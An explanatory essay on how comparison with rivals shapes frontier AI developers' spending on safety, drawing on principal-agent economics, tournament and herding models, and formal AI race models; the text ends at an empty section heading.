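# Relative performance pressure among AI developers and its effect on safety investment

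## Who compares AI developers, and what counts as safety investment

Relative performance pressure is the pressure a company faces when its investors, staff and customers judge it against its rivals as well as on its own results. Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) face a good deal of it because they are few, sell similar products, publish scores on the same tests, and recruit from the same small pool of researchers. They also spend money on making their systems less likely to cause harm, and that spending competes for resources with the work that mostly determines their standing.

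Suppose a developer moves a tenth of its computing power, the specialised chips it uses to train and test models, from capability research, which makes models able to do more, to safety research. Its next model may come out some weeks later than planned or score a few points lower. If rivals have not made a similar shift, the developer could then fall in the rankings by which others judge it. The model may well be safer, but a ranking based on coding or mathematics scores will not reflect that. Managers who foresee the drop have a reason to keep the computing power in capability research, or to wait until a rival moves first. No study has yet directly measured whether they act on that reason.

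### Judging by comparison

Relative performance evaluation means judging or paying someone by results compared with those of peers rather than by results alone. Suppose a firm owns ten ice-cream kiosks along one beach, and one manager sells 300 cones on a hot Saturday. The owner learns little from that figure alone, because hot weather raises sales. But if the other nine kiosks averaged 250, the extra 50 cones must come from something particular to that kiosk, quite possibly the manager's work, since all ten had the same weather. On a wet Saturday, the same manager would look just as good selling 90 cones against an average of 40. The main reason for using comparison is that it removes the luck all peers share, though it doesn't remove luck that affects only one kiosk, such as a broken freezer.

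Comparing sales between kiosks does not capture the benefit of safety work. If a manager closes an hour early to clean the freezer, the owner can count the lost sales but never sees the illness that the cleaning prevented. If customers do fall ill and the news scares bathers away from the whole beach, sales drop at all ten kiosks, so comparing them doesn't reveal the damage, just as it doesn't reveal the effect of rain. Economists have derived the conditions under which this distorts a manager's choices.

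Some shocks affect AI developers as a group. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, relayed a *Financial Times* account of how OpenAI cut the valuation it was seeking from at least $1.4 trillion in September 2026 to $1.25 trillion. Doubts about the returns on AI had also hurt Nvidia, Meta and Google. To judge how much of the cut reflects OpenAI itself, an investor would naturally compare it with Anthropic, the company most like it. Investors did so, and some argued that OpenAI's heavy losses meant the two should not be judged by the same standard. OpenAI responded by citing its revenue growth and its numbers of users and business customers, and none of the measures raised by either side concerned safety.

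### The developers and their owners

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The main ones in the United States are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and the leading ones in China include Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. Their ownership affects who can compare them and how often.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest flotation in history according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price of $83, and traded near $95 that afternoon. Trading updates a listed company's valuation every few seconds, whereas investors value a private company only when it raises money or someone sells a stake.

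xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, merged early in 2026 with his rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June. Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026), published in February, contained the prediction that SpaceX's shareholders would mainly be buying a space company with an AI business attached, which would complicate comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic. The first half of that has not aged well. In the third quarter the AI segment brought in $7.56 billion of SpaceX's $14.6 billion in revenue, as Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reported. But comparison is still awkward, because the segment includes computing capacity that SpaceX leases to Anthropic and Google. Some of what looks like success against rivals is rent from them.

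Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta trains its models in-house. Both Alphabet and Meta have been publicly traded for years and earn most of their revenue from advertising, so a shareholder unhappy with the AI laboratory's performance can only sell shares in the whole company.

In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially to go public, and Kitson reports that the listing is expected in the first half of 2027. Accounts of the reason for the wait conflict. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ruled out a 2026 listing in a September interview, citing "everything happening with safety" and adding that "we don't feel pressure on that". Kitson instead attributes the postponement to Anthropic's flotation and the market's scepticism. The timing fits that explanation poorly, since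 Altman ruled out 2026 two months before Anthropic's shares began trading. But this does not show that safety was the true reason. A company that expected a cool reception from investors would also have reason to wait, and stronger reason to explain the delay some other way in public.

Of the two Chinese companies, Moonshot AI is closer to going public. It has reportedly filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing (The Information, *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*) and aims to list early in 2027 after reaching a $50 billion valuation (Euronews, *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*, 2026). DeepSeek was still raising private capital in October. It is targeting a Shanghai listing in the second quarter of 2027 at the earliest, according to a second-hand summary (China Money Network, *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China’s AI IPO Rush*, 2026). According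 to the same summary, DeepSeek's commercial investors accepted non-voting shares that they cannot sell for five years, which leaves them few ways to punish the company if it falls behind. Yet DeepSeek reportedly sought outside money so that it could offer stock options to researchers whom rivals were recruiting, which suggests that it was responding to its own staff comparing it with those rivals.

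Similarly, in August 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees not to worry that Anthropic might go public first, since OpenAI was "running its own race" (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI CFO Sarah Frier Tells Employees Not To Worry About Anthropic's IPO*). Her reassurance suggests that some employees were already comparing the two companies. Employees with shares have an investor's interest in a rival's progress and, unlike most investors, can also go and work for it.

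All these audiences can judge only what they can see. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that almost all leading developers publish their results on capability tests, while few publish results on tests of responsible conduct. The report also covers the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The press and investors can therefore compare developers easily on capability, but only with incomplete data on safety.

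### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment means the money, computing power, staff and testing time that a developer spends on making its AI systems less likely to cause harm. It includes research on alignment, which means finding ways to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend and to notice when it does not. It also includes testing before release, in which staff or outside experts check a model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and for deceptive or reckless behavior. Safeguards against misuse count too, such as filters that block requests for help with a weapon and people who review suspicious accounts, as does security work to stop outsiders from stealing a model or tampering with it.

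Delaying a release out of caution also counts as safety investment. A developer that holds back a finished model for two months of further tests may pay little for the tests themselves, but it gives up two months of sales and perhaps its place at the top of the rankings. Its accounts will show neither loss as an expense, so any figure drawn from them understates what the developer gave up.

Safety work is hard to separate from product work because much of it serves both purposes. Training a model to follow instructions faithfully makes it less likely to do damage and also easier to sell. A bank will not buy a model that leaks its customers' data, so even a developer with no interest in safety would pay for security. Even careful classifications group the work differently. Stanford HAI's scheme includes misuse as well as cyber threats under security, and it separates safety from robustness,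 which includes withstanding hostile inputs. A filter against weapons requests would therefore count as security in that scheme, while one developer might record it as safety and another as product engineering. Either developer could raise its reported safety spending just by reclassifying a team.

Safety investment could be defined as work the developer would do even if it brought in no customers. This is probably the right test in principle, because peer comparison threatens such work most, while work that attracts customers is easier to justify. But outsiders cannot apply the test, and insiders may not know the answer. Besides using resources, safety work can reduce a model's performance. Stanford HAI cites recent research in which gains in safety came with losses in accuracy. A budget figure would not include those losses either.

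Differences in size also make companies hard to compare. The safety share is safety investment as a fraction of a developer's total research spending, research staff or computing power. It can fall while safety investment rises. If a company grows from 1,000 researchers to 2,000 and its safety researchers increase from 100 to 150, its share by staff falls from 10% to 7.5%. The three fractions can also differ, because a safety team may have many people but little computing power. The share is usually the better measure of how much priority a developer gives safety, but the absolute amount may matter more for whether the work gets done.

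The peer norm is the usual level of safety investment among the companies a developer is compared with, so it depends on which companies those are. xAI might look like a low spender compared with Anthropic and OpenAI, but it would have no norm to meet if it were compared with other rocket companies.

### Three possible results of comparison

Peer comparison could lower the average safety share, draw developers towards the peer norm, or make them compete to be safer. The invented figures below show the safety shares of four developers, in per cent, before comparison begins and after each of these effects occurs alone.

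| | A | B | C | D | Average | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Lower average | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Convergence | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Competition to be safer | 4 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 8 |

A level effect is a rise or fall in the average amount of safety work across developers. If each developer cuts safety work to gain on the others, the average falls. Their ranking may end up the same, with less safety work behind every model.

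The convergence effect, a narrowing of differences in safety spending, has a different cause. A manager whose company spends about as much on safety as its rivals has a defence after an accident. One who spent less will take the blame, and one who spends more has to justify the expense to investors every year in which nothing goes wrong. Both have a reason to move towards the middle, whatever they think the right amount is. Whether this is welcome depends on the developer. In the example, developer A more than doubles its share, while developer D gives up almost a third. Differences can also narrow while average spending falls. If B, C and D all came down to A's 2%, the gap would vanish and the average share would drop by two thirds.

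Comparison raises safety spending only if people whose opinion matters to a developer can see how safe each company is and prefer the safer one. In early 2026, an Axios journalist judged that Anthropic's safety-first stance was its strongest differentiator but also its biggest constraint, because customers were pressing for fewer limits. The same policy can attract one audience and put off another, so whether comparison raises or lowers safety investment depends on which audience the company needs more.

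To tell these results apart, a researcher would need each developer's annual safety investment, measured under one definition that an outside auditor had checked. A change in the average would show a level effect, and a change in the spread would show a convergence effect, but neither would show that comparison was the cause. Safety's share of research spending might fall because total research budgets had grown sharply or because safety work had become cheaper, and developers' shares might converge because a new law set a minimum. The researcher would therefore also want the pressure of comparison to change at different times for different companies. The stock market listings nearly provide this, with SpaceX in June 2026, Anthropic in November and OpenAI perhaps in 2027, but three companies is a very small sample, and each could adjust its spending well before its stock began trading.

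No public series of audited figures on safety spending exists. The available figures are scattered and use different definitions, so the case has to rely on several kinds of indirect evidence.

Economic theory can show how managers would act if they faced particular rewards and could hide particular information from the people judging them, but not whether AI companies fit those assumptions. Mathematical models of AI races add the chance of a disaster and show which conditions make it more likely, though the modelers mostly had to choose the numbers themselves. The records of fund managers and company executives show how people respond to comparison when their careers are at stake, in work where mistakes usually cause financial losses rather than deaths. Accident and inspection records from other industries show what happens to safety when a company is short of money, which is a related but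 different pressure. A controlled experiment can isolate the effect of a ranking because the researcher decides who sees it, but only on volunteers who play for small stakes. Evidence on how investors and researchers choose between AI developers can show whether anyone rewards safety, but not how the developers respond. The developers' own policies, staffing and release decisions are the most direct evidence and also the hardest to interpret, because the companies decide what to publish and more than one motive will usually fit, as with the timing of OpenAI's listing.

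## Economic theory of being judged against peers

Economists began studying comparison with peers to solve a problem in setting pay. An owner sees a manager's results but not the manager's effort, and results also depend on luck. Pay that rises with results encourages effort, but it also makes the manager's income vary with luck, and most people want compensation for bearing that risk. Comparing managers with their peers removes the effect of the luck they share. The resulting theory is about salespeople, building contractors, fund managers and company executives. It needs some adapting to apply to AI developers, and some of its assumptions fit them better than others.

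### Removing shared luck

Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) showed that comparing managers helps an owner only through the information it provides, not through rivalry itself. If two managers' luck were unrelated, tying one's pay to the other's results would only add risk.

With two managers the reasoning fits in a few lines. Let each manager's result be the sum of effort e, a shock z that hits both, and private luck u:

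x₁ = e₁ + z + u₁
x₂ = e₂ + z + u₂

The owner pays the first manager a fixed salary β plus a reward of strength α on the result, after subtracting some fraction b of the other manager's result:

w₁ = β + α(x₁ − b·x₂)

An extra unit of effort earns the first manager α whatever b is, so the owner can choose b purely to reduce risk. The best choice is

b = σz² / (σz² + σu²)

where σz² is the variance of the shared shock and σu² the variance of each manager's private luck. If all luck is shared, b is 1 and only the difference between the two results counts. If none is, b is 0 and the owner ignores the second manager. With a shared variance of 9 and a private variance of 1, b is 0.9, and the variance of the measure behind the manager's pay falls from 10 to 1.9.

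A less noisy measure of performance justifies a stronger reward. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives the best strength of reward for a single task as α = 1/(1 + r·σ²·c″), where r is the manager's dislike of risk, σ² the variance of the measure, and c″ the rate at which further effort becomes more costly. If r·c″ equals 0.1, the comparison above raises α from 0.50 to 0.84, so the owner can tie pay more closely to results.

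The quality of the comparison depends on the peers. Magill and Quinzii (2006) report that the average result of the other managers contains all the useful information about the shared shock when the shocks are normally distributed and production takes a particular form. Averaging over many peers also cancels out their private luck. An investor who compares OpenAI with Anthropic alone has no such average, so Anthropic's private luck affects the judgement of OpenAI. In the numerical case, the remaining variance is 1.9, of which 0.81 comes from the other manager's luck.

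The formula also quantifies the kiosk owner's difficulty with a scare that empties the whole beach. If one developer's carelessness lowers its own results and its rival's by 100 each, and b is 0.9, its measured loss is only 10. Holmström similarly warns, though more mildly, that removing the whole effect of oil prices from oil company executives' pay would distort their investment decisions.

### Prizes for rank

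A tournament is a contest in which reward depends on rank and not on the size of the lead. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, asked whether paying by rank wastes effort, and found that it need not. Take two equally able workers whose output is effort plus luck. The one with the higher output receives W more than the other. A little more effort raises a worker's chance of winning by h, the probability density of the difference in their luck at the current gap between them. Each worker therefore adds effort until

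W × h(0) = the cost of one more unit of effort

The zero appears because equally able workers make equal efforts. An employer who knows h can set W so that effort stops where its cost equals the value of the output. If the workers don't mind risk, paying by rank then produces the same efficient effort as paying by output. Shared luck doesn't affect the ranking, since it raises or lowers both outputs together. Nalebuff and Stiglitz, in *Prizes and incentives*, count this automatic adjustment to common changes among the main advantages of competitive pay, which they find preferable to individual rewards when the environment is very uncertain.

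AI development is uncertain, but the efficiency result requires an employer who chooses the prize and wants only the output that determines rank. Customers, investors and job applicants together create the prize for having the most capable model, without anyone choosing its size, and it may be far larger than the benefit to anyone of having that model a month sooner. When two developers are level, one that moves a unit of effort from capability to safety gives up W × h(0) in expected prize. If its rival does the same, neither company's chance of winning changes. The loss from moving alone is largest when the two are level, because the density h peaks at zero if luck has a bell-shaped distribution. A developer that is far ahead or far behind loses little by moving effort to safety.

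Prizes for rank also affect how much risk contestants accept, but theory gives no single answer on how. *Fund Tournaments and Asset Bubbles* (Sato, 2015) models fund managers who know that an asset is overpriced and must decide when to sell. Selling early secures a middling rank. Holding on may bring a top rank, or the worst rank if the crash comes before they sell. After the crash, each ranked manager keeps a fraction exp(−θγ) of the clients' money, where γ runs from 0 for the best rank to 1 for the worst, and a higher θ makes rank matter more.

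When θ, the steepness of the contest, is 0.5, the middle rank keeps 78% of the money and the bottom rank 61%, so an even gamble between top and bottom is worth about 80%, barely more than the middle rank a manager gets by playing safe. When θ is 5, the middle rank keeps 8% and the same gamble is worth 50%. Managers in the steep contest hold on and prolong the bubble. In a moderate contest, fear of the crash can outweigh the appeal of the top rank, and ranked managers may sell sooner than managers who face no ranking. If skipping safety tests resembles holding on, a winner-take-all market would encourage it, while a market that leaves the second and third developers with good businesses might even discourage it. The comparison is flawed because Sato's managers lose their own clients in a crash, whereas an AI accident may mostly harm people who have no dealings with the developer.

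### Rewarding one task and starving another

Unlike the models discussed so far, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the manager several tasks rather than one. Its theory fits safety more closely than any other in this literature. It starts from the objection that paying teachers by their pupils' test scores may lead them to work harder at whatever the test covers and drop curiosity, creative thinking and clear speech, which it doesn't cover.

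Their clearest result concerns a home-remodelling contractor who divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and care and courtesy, which the homeowner cannot. The contractor is concerned only with the total attention the job takes, so the two tasks compete. The contractor also enjoys work up to a point and will do that much for a flat fee. The job is worthless to the homeowner if it receives no care. If the homeowner offers even a small bonus for timeliness, the contractor spends no time on care, because that time would earn nothing, and the homeowner gets a punctual but worthless job. With a flat fee, the contractor has no reason to favor either task and will divide the time as the homeowner asks. The best bonus is therefore zero, even when the contractor is indifferent to risk and the measure of timeliness is good.

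Most jobs are less extreme. For the case of two tasks, only the first of them measurable, Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best reward on the measured task:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·σ₁²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more work on each task is worth to the owner. C₁₂ is the amount by which work on one task raises the cost of work on the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task's own cost rises. The term subtracted in the numerator is the damage to the unmeasured task. If it exceeds B₁, the owner should penalise measured output, even though it is valuable.

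For an AI developer, capability is the measured task and much safety work is unmeasured, and both draw on the same computing power and researchers. Comparison with peers filters out shared luck, which lowers σ₁², the noise in the measured task. Lower noise raises the best α₁, the strength of the reward for capability, and a higher α₁ draws attention away from safety. An owner who understands this will still strengthen the reward for capability once rivals provide a benchmark, and will accept somewhat less safety in exchange. Holmström warns more generally in his lecture that relative evaluation may distort how people divide their time when they have several tasks.

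He also gives the example of BP, which had encouraged its exploration arm to pursue measurable results aggressively before the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. He thinks this was likely one of the causes. Inspectors can monitor safety but struggle to monitor how strictly people follow the rules, and a slightly late repair to a backup system looks almost harmless at the time.

The theory is too optimistic in one respect when applied to AI developers. The homeowner suffers from a careless job and so has a strong reason to drop the bonus. In the formula, B₂ counts only the harm or benefit that reaches the owner. An AI developer's investors may bear a small part of the harm from a disaster, while the public bears the rest. B₂ is then small, the numerator stays close to B₁, and the investors see no problem to correct.

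Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, so that each job can have suitable pay. A developer follows this advice when it sets up a separate safety team on fixed salaries. But the person who divides computing power between that team and the others, usually the chief executive, still answers to outside audiences for the whole company's results.

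### Cutting what investors cannot see

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers still neglect unseen work to improve visible results even when investors know they do this and discount those results.

His subject was short-termism, which means giving up larger later value for results that show sooner. Managers in his model care about today's share price. They can raise this year's profit by cutting good long-term investment, and investors cannot see the cut. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investors expect every company to inflate its profit by 10. A company with an underlying profit of 90 makes the cut and reports 100. Investors subtract 10 and value it correctly. If its managers instead protect the investment, they report 90, but investors still subtract 10 and value the company as if it earned 80. The managers therefore make the cut even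 if it costs the company 12 next year. They stop at 10 because the later losses from deeper cuts would outweigh for them the gain in today's price, and investors can work out that limit.

Hermalin and Weisbach (2017), in their survey *Assessing Managerial Ability*, describe this as a trap in which a manager who departs from the expected behavior suffers for it, even though nobody is deceived. They add that people tend to react more strongly to new information than probability theory justifies. If so, investors respond more to each quarter's figures than the theory assumes, and the temptation is stronger.

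Stein's argument would hold even for a company with no rivals, but comparison with rivals increases the weight that investors put on current results. Investors can learn little about a company's skill or the state of the whole market from a profit figure that reflects both. When they can use rivals' figures to remove the market's effect, they learn more about the company from each point of profit. The share price then responds more to profit, which increases the reward for cutting work that investors can't see.

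Impatient shareholders, who are often blamed for short-termism, discourage long-term investment only when they can't observe it. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that a trader who plans to sell next month still gains from a long-term investment if the share price rises when the company makes it. On this reasoning, a developer can build a data center that will take years to pay off without upsetting short-term holders, because they can see the building and estimate its worth. They have far less information with which to value a two-year research program on detecting deception in models.

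What investors look for can also change. Aghion and Stein (2008) treat a firm's choice between faster growth and higher profit margins as a problem of two competing tasks, and study how the firm's strategy and the stock market's evaluation of it affect each other. They cite anecdotal evidence that investors shift their emphasis over time. If investors started to value safety, firms would put more effort into it, but only into the parts investors could observe.

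### Copying and the fear of standing out

The theories above mostly explain why developers might all spend less on safety, while a second group explains why they might spend similar amounts. This second group is based on career concerns, which is the idea that wanting a good reputation with future employers or investors affects the choices people make today.

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, studied herding, or copying peers even against one's own information because standing out can hurt one's reputation. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment with the same title, set out the model step by step. Two managers decide in turn whether to make the same kind of investment. Each has a private signal about whether it will succeed. Able managers get informative signals and the others get noise, but nobody, including the managers, knows who is able. The market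 observes both decisions and the outcome, then revises its opinion of each manager, which is all the managers care about.

In an invented example, half of all managers are able. An able manager's signal is right 80% of the time, and a less able manager's is right half the time. Before anyone receives a signal, the investment has a 60% chance of success. If the market concludes that a manager read the situation correctly, its belief that the manager is able rises from 50% to 62%. If it concludes the opposite, the belief falls to 29%. The first manager receives a good signal and invests. The second receives a bad signal, which cancels out the first and returns the chance of success to 60%. If the market assumed that the second manager's decision reflected their own signal, its belief that they are able would average 48% if they invested and 42% if they declined, so the second manager invests.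 If success earns 1 and failure loses 2, the investment loses 0.2 on average, and an owner who had seen both signals would have refused it. The market realises that the second manager would have invested whatever the signal, so it learns nothing from the decision.

Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding also required able managers' signals to be correlated. In *Reputational Herding*, Moreno de Barreda (2011) describes this as able managers each seeing part of the same truth while the rest see unrelated noise. Disagreement then reflects badly on both managers, and agreement lets them share the blame for failure. But Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that correlation is unnecessary except at one exact prior probability of success, which is 50% when good and bad signals are equally reliable. In the example above, the second manager copies the first even though their signals are independent,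 and correlation strengthens the effect. Ottaviani and Sørensen's correction makes the theory easier to apply to AI, because it no longer requires that good developers tend to make the same mistakes.

A developer whose private tests suggest that the industry's usual safeguards are too weak could thus adopt them anyway, because failing alongside others would damage its reputation less than failing alone. But herding does not necessarily lead to low spending. If the first developer to commit spends heavily, the second may copy it. The model also assumes that the outcome soon becomes public, which is doubtful for safety, because years without an accident are consistent with both excellent and mediocre safeguards.

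Similar choices don't prove that reputation is the cause, either. Ottaviani and Sørensen compare reputational herding with statistical herding, in which people copy earlier decisions because the information in them outweighs their own. A developer that sees three competent rivals adopt the same testing schedule may reasonably infer that the schedule works.

Zwiebel (1995), in *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation*, reached a related conclusion with a model in which managers don't copy each other. Managers choose between an industry standard and an innovation that gives better results whatever their luck. They know their own ability, but the market doesn't. Because most companies use the standard, the market has an accurate benchmark for managers who use it but a poor one for those who innovate. Pay also drops abruptly if performance looks bad enough, as when a manager is dismissed.

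A simplified version shows why very able and very weak managers innovate while those in between conform. A board dismisses any manager whose measured result falls below a fixed line. Measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 points under the standard and 6 under the innovation, which also adds 1 point to the true result. A middling manager, 5 points above the line, has a dismissal risk of under 1% with the standard and 16% with the innovation. A manager 30 points above the line is safe either way and can innovate to gain the extra point. A manager 3 points below the line has a 7% chance of keeping the job under the standard and a 37% chance under the innovation, and so has good reason to innovate.

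Many safety measures that go beyond standard practice would count as innovations in this sense. If a company withholds a model until outside experts have examined it for six months, investors can no longer tell whether weak sales reflect the delay or a poor model. By Zwiebel's reasoning, a secure leader might do this, but a middling developer would not. A struggling developer might also depart from standard practice, but it could as easily drop safeguards as add them.

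Other models of reputation predict the opposite. Hermalin and Weisbach describe a case in which managers prefer the riskiest project because its result reveals least about them. The prediction depends largely on whether managers know their own ability and on how sharply their rewards fall after a poor result. Tests on real fund managers and executives are therefore needed to show which tendency is stronger.

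### An illustration with three developers

A small model can hold both kinds of pressure at once. It is an illustration, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic and no claim to match any real company. Developer i chooses its safety share sᵢ, in per cent, to maximise

vᵢ·sᵢ − sᵢ²/2 − k(sᵢ − m) − (g/2)(sᵢ − m)²

Here m is the average safety share, which each developer takes as given. The first two terms represent the developer's own preferences, which alone would lead it to choose a share of vᵢ. The third term is the loss from falling behind on capability, where each point of safety share above the average reduces the developer's standing by k. The last term is a penalty for differing from the average in either direction, which grows with the distance at a rate set by g.

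At the best choice, one more point of safety share brings no net gain, so

vᵢ − sᵢ − k − g(sᵢ − m) = 0

Averaging this over all developers removes the g term, because deviations from an average sum to zero. That leaves

m = mean(v) − k

Substituting this back gives each developer's distance from the average:

sᵢ − m = (vᵢ − mean(v)) / (1 + g)

The parameter k appears only in the first result and g only in the second. Ranking on capability lowers every share by the same amount (the level effect). The fear of standing out shrinks the differences between shares without changing their average (the convergence effect). The table applies the formulas to three developers with v of 6, 9 and 12, and also includes cases where developers compare themselves with one particular rival.

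| Pressure | First | Second | Third | Average | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comparison (k = 0, g = 0) | 6 | 9 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Ranking on capability (k = 3, g = 0) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Ranking and fear of standing out (k = 3, g = 1) | 4.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Fear of differing from the lowest spender (k = 0, g = 1) | 6 | 7.5 | 9 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Fear of differing from the highest spender (k = 0, g = 1) | 9 | 10.5 | 12 | 10.5 | 3 |
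| Competition to be safer (k = −3, g = 0) | 9 | 12 | 15 | 12 | 6 |

In the second row, each developer has cut three points to improve its standing, but because all three did so, their distances from the average are unchanged. Counting only its own first two terms, each is worse off by 4.5, a loss that the shares alone don't show. All three would gain from an agreement to return to 6, 9 and 12, but each would then be tempted to break it.

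In the fourth row, the average falls from 9 to 7.5 even though nobody ranks the developers on capability. The only change is that m, the point of reference, is now the share of the lowest spender. Investors might cause this by asking why a company needs a larger safety team than its leanest rival. The second developer then settles halfway between its preferred 9 and the reference of 6, and the third halfway between 12 and 6. Fear of standing out doesn't change the average when every developer compares itself with the middle, but here it produces a level effect. If journalists and customers treated the most careful developer as the standard, the same fear would raise the average to 10.5.

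A negative k means that audiences reward a developer for being safer than its peers. With k at −3 and the rest of the formula unchanged, all three shares rise by three points. Comparison can therefore help or harm safety, depending on the sign of k and on whom developers are afraid to differ from, and both of these are empirical questions that theory alone can't resolve.

The model makes several simplifications. It assumes that developers ignore their own effect on the average, m, although with only three developers each makes up a third of it. If they took this effect into account, the cost of a point of safety share would be 2 instead of 3, and the average in the second row would be 7. The model also applies the same penalty for being above the average as for being below it, though audiences that cannot observe safety spending may never notice a developer that falls short. Finally, it leaves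 out accidents and the prize for finishing first, both of which formal models of AI races include.

### When a founder cannot be dismissed

Most of these theories assume that managers can lose their jobs or that they suffer when the share price falls. A founder who holds a majority of the votes can ignore both risks for a long time, so the assumption fails for such a founder, though at different points in different theories.

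Zwiebel's argument weakens the most, because a founder of middling ability who doesn't face abrupt dismissal for poor results has no threshold to stay above and no need for an accurate benchmark. Herding weakens too, since a founder who never expects to look for another job has less to fear from being wrong alone. Similarly, the established fund managers in Sato's model have steady clients and ignore rank. Stein's trap depends on managers caring about the current share price, and a founder who doesn't intend to sell has less reason to care. But the company may still have to issue shares to raise money, and its staff may hold shares they want to sell. Pressure can then come from the staff, as it reportedly did at DeepSeek.

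Tournaments and competing tasks can affect behavior without a threat of dismissal. Customers still prefer the best model, whoever controls the company that makes it, and a founder who badly wants to be first has a personal incentive to improve capability. In the three-developer model, these incentives would make k positive even if every investor were indifferent.

Ownership gives a founder one reason to be careful that a hired manager lacks. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that people who own the asset they work with look after its long-term value, while employees on strong bonuses neglect it. A founder whose wealth is mostly in one company would lose heavily if an accident destroyed it. However, this incentive only covers losses up to the company's value, and an advanced AI system might cause more harm than that.

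When k and g are both close to zero, a developer's safety share is v. A founder can then spend 12 if v is 12, or 2 if v is 2, whatever rivals do.

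## Models of competing AI developers

Formal models of AI races include a prize for getting ahead and a possible disaster that would hurt every competitor. A developer that speeds up keeps the full benefit of its better chance at the prize but bears only part of the added danger. In most of the models, this can make developers move faster or take less care than they would all like. Results differ on whether rivals should know more about each other.

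### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

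The parameter μ sets how much skill counts. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point. When μ is 8, differences in skill can separate teams by up to eight points. When μ is 0.5, they can separate teams by at most half a point, so dropping all precautions can outweigh any difference in skill.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. Suppose that no team knows any capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth e·s more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But with n teams it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has only added ε to the risk of disaster. The two effects balance when

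s = μ / (e·n)

with complete safety, s = 1, as the upper limit.

If every team knows every capability, what matters is the margin Δ between the best two. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must lower its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The most safety the leader can afford without tempting the second team to overtake is therefore

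s = Δ / e

again up to a limit of 1. A leader with a narrow margin takes almost no precautions. When teams know only their own capability, strong teams are careful and weak ones gamble. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with e at 1 and gives the probability of disaster in per cent.

| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 2 | Two teams, μ = 8 | Five teams, μ = 8 |
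|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Only their own | 33 | 67 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Everyone's | 42 | 67 | 12 | 27 |

Adding teams lowers the danger only when skill counts for a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weaker, which becomes less likely as the number of teams grows.

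In the model, disaster is never more likely when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own, than when they have some knowledge. Whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on enmity. With two teams and both e and μ at 0.5, the probability of disaster is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own. AI developers publish scores on the same capability tests, so their situation is closer to public knowledge than to no knowledge.

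### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm has limited resources and chooses how to divide them between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each devotes a smaller fraction of its resources to safety, according to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work.

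In the model, reaching AGI has a positive expected value for a firm only if the market is below a critical size. Firms race even when the market is larger and the expected value is negative. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. An executive could therefore sincerely warn about the technology while spending billions on it, and would not need to be especially public-spirited to ask for rules that bind everyone.

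Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on how dangerous AGI is reverses once the number of firms passes the critical size. In a market with few firms, extra resources may make AGI safer, because the firms spend part of them on safety. Limiting developers' access to chips could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a concentrated industry.

### How much of the speed comes from the contest

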